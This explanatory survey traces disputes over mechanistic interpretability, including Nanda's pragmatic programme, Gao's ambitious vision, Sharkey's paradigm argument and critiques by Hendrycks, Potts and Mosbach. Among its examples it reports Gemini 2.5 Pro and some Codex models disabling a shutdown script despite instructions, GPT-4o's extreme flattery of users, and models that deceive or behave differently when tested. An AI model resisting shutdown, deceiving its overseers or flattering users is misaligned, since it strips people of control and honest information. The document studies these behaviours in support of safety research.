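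Others have begun to try the method informally. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the research shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. In comments on the LessWrong post *A global workspace in language models*, users describe readings unrelated to the topic of the conversation, mostly in the earlier layers. One user guessed that the lens was mapping vague early representations to words the model had been trained to avoid. An auditor who saw only such a reading could easily take it for something the model was hiding.

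## Published predictions and the dispute over goals

Leading interpretability researchers have often publicly predicted what their field would achieve, and some have since changed their minds. By the end of 2025, leading researchers disagreed openly about whether anyone should still try to understand a large model completely.

*Zoom In*, which Chris Olah co-wrote in 2020, proposed that networks consist of features and circuits that people can read, but called this speculative. In July 2024, two months after Anthropic published its features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Olah warned that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might be missing a great many rare features, which he compared to dark matter. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, compared with the tens of millions of features in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

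### An "MRI for AI"

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, a month after Anthropic's first attribution graphs. He wrote that the goal had often felt very distant, but that recent results had convinced him the field was on the right track. He mentioned the graphs and the auditing game in which several teams found a planted fault, some with the help of interpretability tools. He hoped for a kind of brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a model's tendencies to lie and seek power, as well as the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as doctors use MRI before and after treatment.

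Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared that even this might be too late, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore asked other companies to spend more on the research, and governments to make developers disclose how they test their models. He also argued that limiting chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. But he opposed a legal duty to scan models, since nobody yet knew what such a law should require.

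Nobody can check the longer forecast until 2030 at the earliest. The 2027 goal will be hard to check because nobody can tell whether the tools detect most of a model's problems without knowing how many it has. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic now uses internal tools in its audits before release, but similar tools added little or nothing in two 2026 tests where the researchers knew the answers. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, and said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over its competitors.

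### Nanda's change of mind

Three months later, Neel Nanda gave a less hopeful account in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but now saw interpretability as one useful safety tool among many. The episode's summary describes this as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", and its introduction calls the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

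Nanda wanted to correct the belief that people could trust a neural network once they had interpreted it. As Wiblin put it in the interview, researchers who understood 90% of a model could still miss deception in the other 10%. Nanda thought that even a moderately reliable way to find deception would be very helpful if developers combined it with other safeguards.

Nanda used Meng and colleagues' experiments on editing facts to show how easily researchers become overconfident. An edit may override the old fact without removing it. After researchers edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, it may also answer "Rome" when a prompt mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born. Nanda thinks many methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge likewise only suppress it, which matters if the developer plans to release the weights.

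### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that his team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team gives several reasons for thinking that the goal is not within reach:

- SAEs reconstruct activations with errors that show no sign of going away. Larger SAEs find concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error can't all be meaningless interference.
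- Models partly repair themselves after an ablation, which blurs the results of causal experiments.
- Current models write long chains of reasoning, choose their words partly at random and use other software. Explaining this behaviour takes much more than explaining one next-token prediction.
- Models designed to be readable, such as weight-sparse transformers, show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the leading ones.

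Nanda's team suspects that a network contains some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. In this view, researchers have succeeded mostly with the legible structure and made little progress on the rest. The team doesn't claim to have shown that complete understanding is impossible.

"A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" proposes that researchers choose a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and a proxy task, which they can attempt on today's models to measure progress towards it. For example, someone who wants to stop future models from behaving differently during tests can't experiment on those models, but can try to suppress the same behaviour in a current one. Success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are approaching the goal. They have to keep checking whether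 the task still represents what they care about, because a lie detector that reacts only to statements such as "I should lie now" might do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

The team drew this lesson from its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. Its researchers improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, but did not know what each improvement would make possible. They learned more from testing SAE probes on unfamiliar data.

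*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends starting with the simplest method. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and learned that a shutdown would interrupt it. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda had worried that this might be real resistance, but a colleague read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was trying to reconcile the request with its instruction to finish the problems. Once the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team ended the project without examining any activations. When another group, Palisade, made the same change, some of OpenAI's Codex models still sometimes resisted. Reading a model's reasoning is a sensible first step, but it would fail if the text left out the model's real reasons.

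The programme still allows researchers to follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, if they start with something likely to matter. They should then confirm their idea with a task or a successful prediction, or drop it. One such project compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already do this, but was bad at doing it at the right time. They generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

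A project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took longer than these limits would allow. The researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that they could test. Nanda's team admires this approach but attributes part of its success to Lindsey's early access to new models. A commenter on the post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But they expect plenty of it to happen anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

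### The case for complete understanding

In the same week, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He spoke for himself, not for OpenAI's team.

Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and together they may be misleading. A debugger shows what is happening inside the program, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Looking inside a model would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model that plans to deceive its developers acts just like an honest one.

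His second argument is that advanced AI will probably be very different from current models, so developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares them to someone who fixes software by changing settings until the bug disappears. A deeper understanding might still apply to new systems, or at least let developers know before a method fails.

Gao also thinks ambitious research has good ways to measure progress. Researchers can test circuits with causal scrubbing, or replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and see how much worse the model performs. Tigges and colleagues' 2026 test of neuron descriptions was a mild version of the second approach. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and others can devise, so researchers have to use weaker measures and tighten them as methods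 improve. But stricter tests make new results look no more impressive than old ones, so researchers have little reason to use them unless the field learns to value rigour.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's results with the 2022 circuit that picks the right name in a sentence. That circuit's 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In weight-sparse models, his team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining an existing one. He hopes researchers can build an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

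One commenter doubted that "full understanding" was a coherent goal, because nobody can hold every detail of a large model in their head, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable, the commenter found it unclear why their work should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a weakness in pragmatic methods. When developers use a detector's output to train a model, they also reward the model for hiding whatever the detector looks for. Someone who understood the cause of a problem might be able to correct it directly.

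### Does the field need a new paradigm?

Lee Sharkey had already argued for a different kind of change. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and standards that the members of a field share. Many interpretability researchers think their field doesn't have one yet. A forum post titled *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) illustrates the danger of lacking one with an example of people who measure an unknown quantity in a gas. The quantity rises when the gas gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so they conclude that it "must be polysemantic". The quantity is entropy, and the two cases look unrelated to them because they lack that concept.

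Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, replies that the field does have a paradigm, which it inherited from neuroscience and early research on neural networks. The idea that a network represents things by patterns spread over many neurons comes from that earlier work, as do many of the field's methods. In the 1950s, neuroscientists were already looking for the images that most excite a neuron, and they disabled parts of the brain long before researchers ablated attention heads. But he thinks this paradigm has not led to much progress on brains either.

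Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. The first, from about 2012 to 2021, showed that networks contain readable structure, and ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons. The second relied on SAEs and entered a crisis in 2025. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, large dictionaries split features that small ones kept whole, and nobody could say clearly what it meant for a feature to span several layers. Sharkey sees DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs in March 2025 as the final setback that brought on this crisis.

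He suggests that a third wave might begin with parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes the full set of weights W as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The components must add up to the original weights. Each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. If a tiny network doubles its first input and multiplies its second by five, one component could contain the 2 and the other the 5. When the second input is zero, removing the second component doesn't change the output. In a language model, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue, and researchers should be able to remove it without affecting answers about anything else.

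This would make mechanisms the basic units of explanation, and a feature would be whatever property of the input activates a mechanism. The components have to add up to W, so the method can't leave out part of the network the way an SAE does when it fails to reconstruct some of the activations. The components could still be too complicated to understand. Sharkey, who helped develop the approach, admits it does not yet work reliably on large models. He also describes his history as subjective, since someone who sees interpretability as part of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

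### Judging research by what it makes possible

A critic of the pragmatic programme objected in 2026 that it could reward the wrong research. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but under this programme it competes with prompting and other methods that don't require it. Only projects that beat a baseline would continue, whether or not they explained how the model works. A study could correctly explain why a model refuses certain requests, yet be judged a failure because a better prompt changes the refusals just as well.

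Nanda's team had partly anticipated this problem. It insists on baselines for new methods, but lets researchers validate an explanation by making a surprising prediction that comes true. This answers the objection in principle, but reviewers and employers may still favour an improved safety score because it is easier to recognise than a good explanation.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research by the decisions it makes possible. They call a result actionable if it leads people to do something outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have done. They judge a result by how precisely the action is specified and how well it has been shown to help. A paper whose only stated use is that it "could inform safety research" does badly on both. They also want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning,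 not just with each other, and to check that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

Their standard covers more than safety. A radiologist might use an explanation to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, and chess grandmasters have learned new concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero. Orgad and colleagues also report that research on induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. That example also supports their opponents, because the people who discovered induction heads were not trying to design Mamba. David Bau had argued for curiosity-driven research in December 2025, on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept his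 point and don't ask every project to have an immediate use.

In November 2026 Barez and colleagues put the dispute in a wider setting by describing six research orientations, of which the pragmatic and the ambitious are only two. They rated each one:

| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve chosen safety problems without full understanding | Short | High | Medium |
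| Ambitious | Explain completely how a model computes | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and influence what a model will learn | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Use AI systems to find and explain mechanisms | Short | Medium | Low |

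These ratings are judgements. Ambitious research is rated "high" for what complete understanding would offer, since its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. The orientations also overlap. For example, Goodfire's use of AI agents to describe neurons is automated research that could serve the ambitious goal.

### Facts, timelines and values

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Nanda's team calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop, and Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's post. Nanda and Lindsey were also among Sharkey's co-authors on a list of open problems that appeared in a journal in September 2025. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another response from December 2025, credits both the pragmatic and the ambitious side with getting something important right.

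Some of their disagreements are about facts. Researchers can test whether better dictionaries reduce the remaining error, whether any method can score above zero on Gao's strictest tests, and whether small circuits stay readable in more capable models. They could also count how many people work towards each goal. Nanda's team believes most of the field prefers basic science to pragmatic work, but admits it can't easily tell how many are really attempting complete reverse engineering.

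Other disagreements depend on when powerful AI will arrive and what it will look like. Nanda's team takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within two to five years, so it especially values research with quick results. It also expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current language models, whereas Gao expects them to be very different. Anyone who agrees with Gao, or expects AGI to take longer, has a stronger reason to invest in general understanding. But Nanda's team says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, so longer timelines alone would not change its mind.

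Researchers disagree about what the research is for, and better evidence will not settle the disagreement. Nanda's team puts safety first, Orgad and colleagues also include better performance and help for people who use AI at work among the goals, and some researchers simply want to know how networks function. Barez and colleagues describe how to divide resources among these goals as a non-technical problem.

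### Has the field moved in cycles?

The statements below could suggest a repeating cycle of excitement and disappointment.

| Date | Speaker | Expectation or retraction | What prompted it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues | Networks consist of readable features and circuits | Curve and car detectors in an image network | The curve detectors have held up, but most researchers had stopped studying single neurons in language models by about 2023 |
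| About 2023 | Shlegeris | Faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach | Poor scores on causal scrubbing | Researchers have found much smaller circuits, but only for narrow tasks |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | It is beginning to understand language models | SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet | SAEs lost to simpler methods in several tests in 2025 |
| July 2024 | Olah | SAEs may be missing much of a network's "dark matter" | Gaps in the features found so far | SAEs still leave part of the activations unexplained |
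| April 2025 | Amodei | An "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years, and detection of most problems by 2027 | Attribution graphs and an auditing game | Neither date has passed; Anthropic uses internal tools in audits, with uncertain reliability |
| June 2025 | Sharkey | Research based on SAEs is in crisis, and parameter decomposition may replace it | Unsolved problems and DeepMind's results | SAE research continues, and neurons have attracted new interest |
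| July 2025 | Nanda, to Wiblin | Moderate success is likely, but full reverse engineering is not | Disappointing SAEs and the success of simple methods | His team adopted a pragmatic programme in December |
| December 2025 | Gao | Complete understanding is still worth the bet | Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers | A follow-up in 2026 could explain many individual weights |
| October 2026 | Cammarata | People may be able to read neurons directly | Image networks of many sizes, and AI tools for labelling neurons | The first outside tests gave mixed results |

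Nanda and Shlegeris lost much of their earlier hope, while Cammarata became more hopeful about neurons. Olah was both hopeful and worried, and Gao moved from SAEs to sparse models without giving up on complete understanding. In August 2025, soon after Sharkey had described a crisis, Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were multiplying fast while outsiders remained sceptical or dismissive, and called it "an awkward time". Part of the apparent swing in opinion is therefore a change in who was speaking. A list of memorable statements also exaggerates the swing, because researchers seldom announce that their views haven't changed.

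The hopeful periods usually followed a new method, such as feature visualisation, SAEs or attribution graphs. The revival of interest in neurons in 2026 fits this pattern only in part, since neurons were an old unit of study and the AI tools that could examine them quickly were new. The disappointments came when someone scored explanations on new text, tested a circuit with causal scrubbing or compared SAEs with a linear probe, so they reflected better testing as well as a change of mood.

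Each disappointment also produced useful results. Curve detectors, induction heads and the algorithm for modular addition are still good explanations of parts of particular networks. Researchers still use activation patching, although the claim that it had shown where a model stores its facts did not hold up. SAEs did poorly at detecting known concepts, but they helped researchers discover that a model can represent whether it has any information about a person or place. Steering with the features that represent this could make the model invent an answer about something unfamiliar, or answer "I don't know" to an easy question. Researchers have repeatedly had difficulty defending the larger claim that they had found the right units for explaining a whole model.

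## How other machine-learning researchers have judged the work

Interpretability researchers have argued about goals mostly among themselves. Other machine-learning researchers have used their results, complained that the results were old, or argued that the field should shrink. The most detailed measurements come from natural-language processing (NLP), where Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues combined a citation analysis with a survey in *From Insights to Actions* (2024).

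### Citations and a survey

Mosbach and colleagues collected all the papers from ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, between 2018 and 2023. They added every paper that cites these or is cited by them, for a total of 185,384 papers, and trained a classifier to sort the added papers by subject. They focused on "interpretability and analysis", which has had its own track at both conferences since 2020.

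That track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout those years. Other researchers also cite its papers often. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine-translation paper from that year, and only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better on this measure. Most of the citations came from outside the subfield, though that share was not unusual among the tracks.

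Because a citation may be only a polite mention, Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside the subfield to see what the citing researchers had done. Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, had marked all of these papers as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. About a third proposed a new method. But of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, which mostly introduced popular datasets, models and methods, 28 were not marked as strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. The researchers concluded that interpretability findings are acknowledged in the most influential NLP research but probably don't drive it.

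Between March and June 2024, 138 people answered the survey, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five considered the research important. Among those who did not work on it, 60% had got research ideas from it and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Most respondents agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. They valued it most for research on bias, where 72% called it very important, and least for engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant.

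These figures probably overstate how highly researchers regard the field, because people who find a subject pointless rarely fill in questionnaires about it. Doctoral students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner rather than a researcher. Respondents who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, gave it less credit for progress in NLP than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that specialists judge the field by its average paper, while outsiders mostly read the famous ones.

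When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most common complaints were that the research had little practical use, did not improve models and gave no guidance on what to do. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected the idea that the research should be useful.

The study by Mosbach and colleagues is limited evidence about the mechanistic community because it counted any research that aims at a deeper understanding of NLP systems, including their outward behaviour. For example, some of the new methods they credit to interpretability build on datasets that measure stereotypes in language models, which can be used without looking inside a model. Their starting set also left out the places where mechanistic researchers published most of their work: machine-learning conferences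 such as NeurIPS and ICML, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and Anthropic's articles. Respondents did name some of this work as an influence. NLP researchers clearly value the study of models, but these data can't be used to work out how much of the credit belongs to the people who call themselves mechanistic.

### The charge of rediscovery

Many NLP researchers who noticed the newcomers in 2023 objected that the newcomers' results were not new. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected some of the complaints from social media. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

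The critics had good examples of earlier work. NLP researchers had been training probes since about 2016. Groups led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger each used activation patching on neural networks in 2020, though Vig's group called it causal mediation analysis. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also had precedents in language research, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven NLP papers on sparse representations, the earliest from 2018.

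Barez and colleagues trace some ideas back further. In the 1990s, researchers extracted finite-state automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states) from recurrent neural networks, which resembles the later search for circuits. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspecting recurrent networks by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

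Researchers who didn't know the NLP literature were also slower to learn from its mistakes. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that, unless the experiment was carefully designed, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. SAE researchers ran into much the same problem in 2025, when Heap and colleagues tested SAEs on random transformers of many sizes. The delay was awkward because the field had set out to improve on saliency maps, some of which were notorious for failing the same kind of test.

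The charge of rediscovery is weaker for circuits. NLP researchers had already described what individual attention heads in BERT attend to, but the research on induction heads explained how heads in two different layers work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this work excited NLP researchers too. The advance is even clearer for quotation marks. Earlier researchers had found a neuron that tracked them, and Gao and colleagues then explained how a small model uses such neurons to close a string correctly. Such an explanation makes it possible to predict when the model will fail.

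Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from NLP, also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. NLP researchers have since benefited from the students and money this brought in.

### Toy problems and chosen examples

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed over 300 works on the internals of neural networks and called the status quo in interpretability research "largely unproductive". They considered the mechanistic programme ambitious but potentially very valuable. They criticised the quality of the research more than its originality, objecting to how researchers chose their problems and tested their answers.

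Researchers often tested their methods on small networks with simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. An engineer can sometimes replace such a network with a model that is readable from the start, so explaining it has little practical value. Simple tasks also make the research easier, because someone studying modular addition can write down some ways to add numbers and look for them in the network. But people train large networks for tasks such as judging whether a contract is fair, for which nobody can write down a list of algorithms.

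Räuker and colleagues called the selective use of examples "harmful and pervasive". If researchers publish only their best cases, readers overestimate the method, and the field may come to favour methods that explain simple parts of a network but fail on complicated ones. They wanted researchers to explain neurons and tasks picked at random or by someone trying to make the method fail.

Räuker and colleagues also accused researchers of mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. Someone who looks at a synthesised image and says that a neuron detects wheels has only a hypothesis. It becomes more credible if it leads to a correct prediction about new inputs, and more useful if it helps an engineer repair the network or find a flaw in it. They therefore supported a proposal for benchmarks in which someone plants flaws in a model and others try to find them with interpretability tools.

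Researchers have since responded to most of these complaints, though not always successfully:

| Complaint in 2022 | Later response | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The models are too small | SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 | Complete explanations of anything but small networks |
| The tasks are too simple | Studies of how Claude plans a rhyme or adds two numbers | Equally detailed accounts of long or open-ended tasks |
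| Researchers select their examples | Scores for random samples of features, and a published success rate of about a quarter for attribution graphs | Detailed case studies of prompts that someone else chose |
| Experts spend too long on each explanation | Automated circuit searches and labels written by language models | Reliable ways to check the automated results |
| There are no good benchmarks | Auditing games, SAEBench and AxBench | Known right answers for models trained in the ordinary way |
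| Engineers can't use the results | Steering experiments in the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Regular advantages over simpler methods |

The auditing games are close to the benchmarks Räuker and colleagues had asked for. But on such tests, prompting and linear probes often beat the more elaborate methods. These results strengthened the complaint that the elaborate methods weren't competitive.

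The critics still saw a need to look inside models. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the 2022 review, and colleagues argued in 2024 that testing models from the outside has serious limits, and Barez and colleagues largely follow that argument. A tester may discover that a chatbot gives bomb-making instructions when the user threatens to delete it, but the test doesn't show why the safeguard failed or which part of the system to repair.

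### Can anyone reduce a complex system to mechanisms?

Räuker and colleagues wanted better mechanistic research, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued for much less of it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They think the field rests on a mistaken assumption about what kind of thing a neural network is.

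In their view, a large network is a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, non-linear connections. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own choices either. A driver asked why she took one parking space and not the one beside it may have no answer, because many small influences combined to produce her choice.

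Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with the weather proves less than they want it to. Meteorologists ignore single molecules, but their forecasts rely on equations for pressure, heat and moving air, which describe how the atmosphere works. Mechanistic researchers also look for units larger than a single weight, such as features and circuits. The atmosphere has parts of a convenient size that behave regularly enough to reason about, but researchers have not established that language models do.

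Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can only work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they suggest, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

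Modular addition supports the critics who argue that a task with a short explanation doesn't need a neural network, because the explanation fits on a page and a programmer could do the same job in one line. But a short explanation may exist without anyone knowing it. Researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were simple enough to teach, although centuries of human play had not produced them. An explanation of a whole model also doesn't have to be short to be useful, just as a driver only needs the part of a country's road map that covers the journey. This holds if the model's parts are reasonably separate, but researchers who try to explain one answer from a large model may still find hundreds of thousands of active neurons.

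Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about exceptions is harder to answer. Any summary of a model keeps the general pattern and drops rare cases, and they point out that the rare cases are often the dangerous ones. A circuit that accounts for most of a behaviour could leave out the one input on which the model does something harmful. Nanda's team reached a similar view, describing networks as a readable core with a long tail of messy rules.

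Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and list methods that excited people and later disappointed them, including feature visualisation and SAEs. One of their examples is a 2023 study in which DeepMind's researchers looked for a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers spent months finding components that seemed to carry out a particular task, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

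This record is selective too. It includes saliency maps, which mechanistic interpretability was meant to replace, and leaves out induction heads and modular addition, where the explanations have mostly held up. But those successes didn't produce a tool for engineers, so they don't refute a complaint about practical usefulness.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons without explaining how the network computes them. A researcher might find the direction that separates honest from dishonest answers and then strengthen it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. They also note that a model often behaves much the same after losing an entire layer, which they take as a sign that the organisation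 of the parts matters more than any single part.

Later evidence partly supports this advice. Simple directions of this kind matched or beat SAE features in AxBench and in the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though in AxBench an ordinary prompt did better than either. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions often become less effective on tasks related but not identical to the original examples. The argument about exceptions applies to directions as well as circuits, because a direction averaged over a few hundred examples can also miss rare cases.

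Hendrycks is not a neutral judge, since he helped develop representation engineering, the most prominent alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Belinkov criticised the paper that introduced representation engineering for ignoring earlier research, so both approaches have been accused of rediscovering earlier work.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reach a more moderate practical conclusion than their title suggests. They would let some mechanistic research continue with fewer resources, and they want people who plan for AI safety to assume that it won't succeed. Planning on that assumption is sensible whether or not one accepts the arguments about complexity, because a safety plan shouldn't depend on a method that doesn't work yet.

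### Potts's replies to the sceptics

In August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford answered several common objections to interpretability, including some also raised by Hendrycks and Hiscott, whom he did not name. Potts has seen whole subjects, such as neural networks, go from being mocked to being dominant, so he thinks it is wiser to judge interpretability one claim at a time than to dismiss it.

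He disagrees with people who think that complex networks can't be explained. He argues that a network is a closed, deterministic system that people built, so it should be easier to understand than a living organism, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. His argument is a good reason to try, though complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that a short description of it exists.

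Other sceptics consider AI an engineering discipline that can advance by trial and error. Potts compares them to structural engineers who see no need for a theory of wind. He accepts that someone might reasonably wait before investing in a particular theory, but thinks that a field with no theories at all will lose in the long run.

He gives more evidence against the claim that interpretability never improves models. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to visualise what an image network was responding to, and used it to build a classifier that was then among the best. He also mentions the influence of induction heads on rivals to the transformer. Researchers who studied how transformers represent the position of a word found better ways to do it, which helped to make today's very long prompts possible. He uses this last example to answer followers of Rich Sutton's "bitter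 lesson", the view that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. The old way of representing position would not have worked for such long texts, however much computing power developers added.

Part of Potts's case rests on a broad definition of interpretability, which includes informal studies of how networks behave. Many machine-learning researchers would just call those studies research. Mosbach and colleagues' finding about the 50 most-cited papers is a fairer measure of how often the specialised field shapes widely used work, and it is less favourable to the field.

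Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. He wrote that he still had no success story to point to, and gave the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery or detected the problem in the model's activations. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would spend heavily on people and AI systems that try to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

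Anthropic's steering experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the following month, come close to the kind of example Potts was looking for, but they helped the company interpret a test rather than fix a fault.

### Hinton and Bengio

Two of the best-known figures in deep learning have doubted that anyone will fully explain a neural network. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, told *Wired* in 2019 that people don't really know how the networks work, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. But his earlier work also supported a more optimistic view. Barez and colleagues recall that in 1986 he showed that a network could learn representations spread over many units, and that single neurons in it encoded features people could interpret.

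Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, went further than Hinton. Xataka reports that in an October 2024 talk for the Future of Life Institute, he said that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might get some interesting clues. He hoped developers could instead break down the process an AI system uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret. This comes from a Spanish translation, so his exact words may have been more qualified.

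Two years later, Barez and colleagues listed Bengio as one of five senior advisors on their survey of mechanistic interpretability. This doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind, because the survey covers methods for catching and controlling bad behaviour as well as attempts at complete explanation, and it doesn't recommend any one approach. A person can believe that nobody will ever explain a whole network and still think the clues are worth having. Barez and colleagues are also cautious about the field's main promise, writing that many researchers assume a mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, but that this assumption is "largely untested".

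### Which criticisms interpretability researchers have accepted

Interpretability researchers now repeat much of what their critics said. Barez and colleagues credit decades of research on sparse coding for today's sparse autoencoders and treat earlier studies of recurrent networks as part of the field's history. They write that researchers often judge their methods by whether the results seem plausible, and they call evaluation and safety benchmarks the most pressing open problems. Räuker and colleagues had said almost the same four years earlier, which suggests that researchers have found this criticism harder to act on than to accept.

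The demand for practical comparisons has had more effect. Nanda's team at DeepMind now starts with the simplest method and expects any new method to beat it. Barez and colleagues reason similarly in recommending methods for particular safety tasks. For auditing a model before release, they suggest behavioural tests, probes and automated audits by language models, but not SAEs or circuits. They list SAEs and circuit discovery as promising for monitoring a model while it runs. For steering a model, they list ordinary prompting alongside steering directions. They also count wasted resources among the field's risks, because money and people that go into interpretability can't go into other safety research.

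Few insiders accept that complexity makes mechanistic explanation hopeless in principle, and even Nanda, who no longer aims for a complete explanation, expects partial ones to be useful. The number of people who keep working on it may depend on opinion outside machine learning. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out that some in the AI safety community, to which many mechanistic researchers belong, already questioned the value of the research. They expected that if that community turned away from the field, many researchers and some funding would leave, but others would continue because they want to understand the tools they use.
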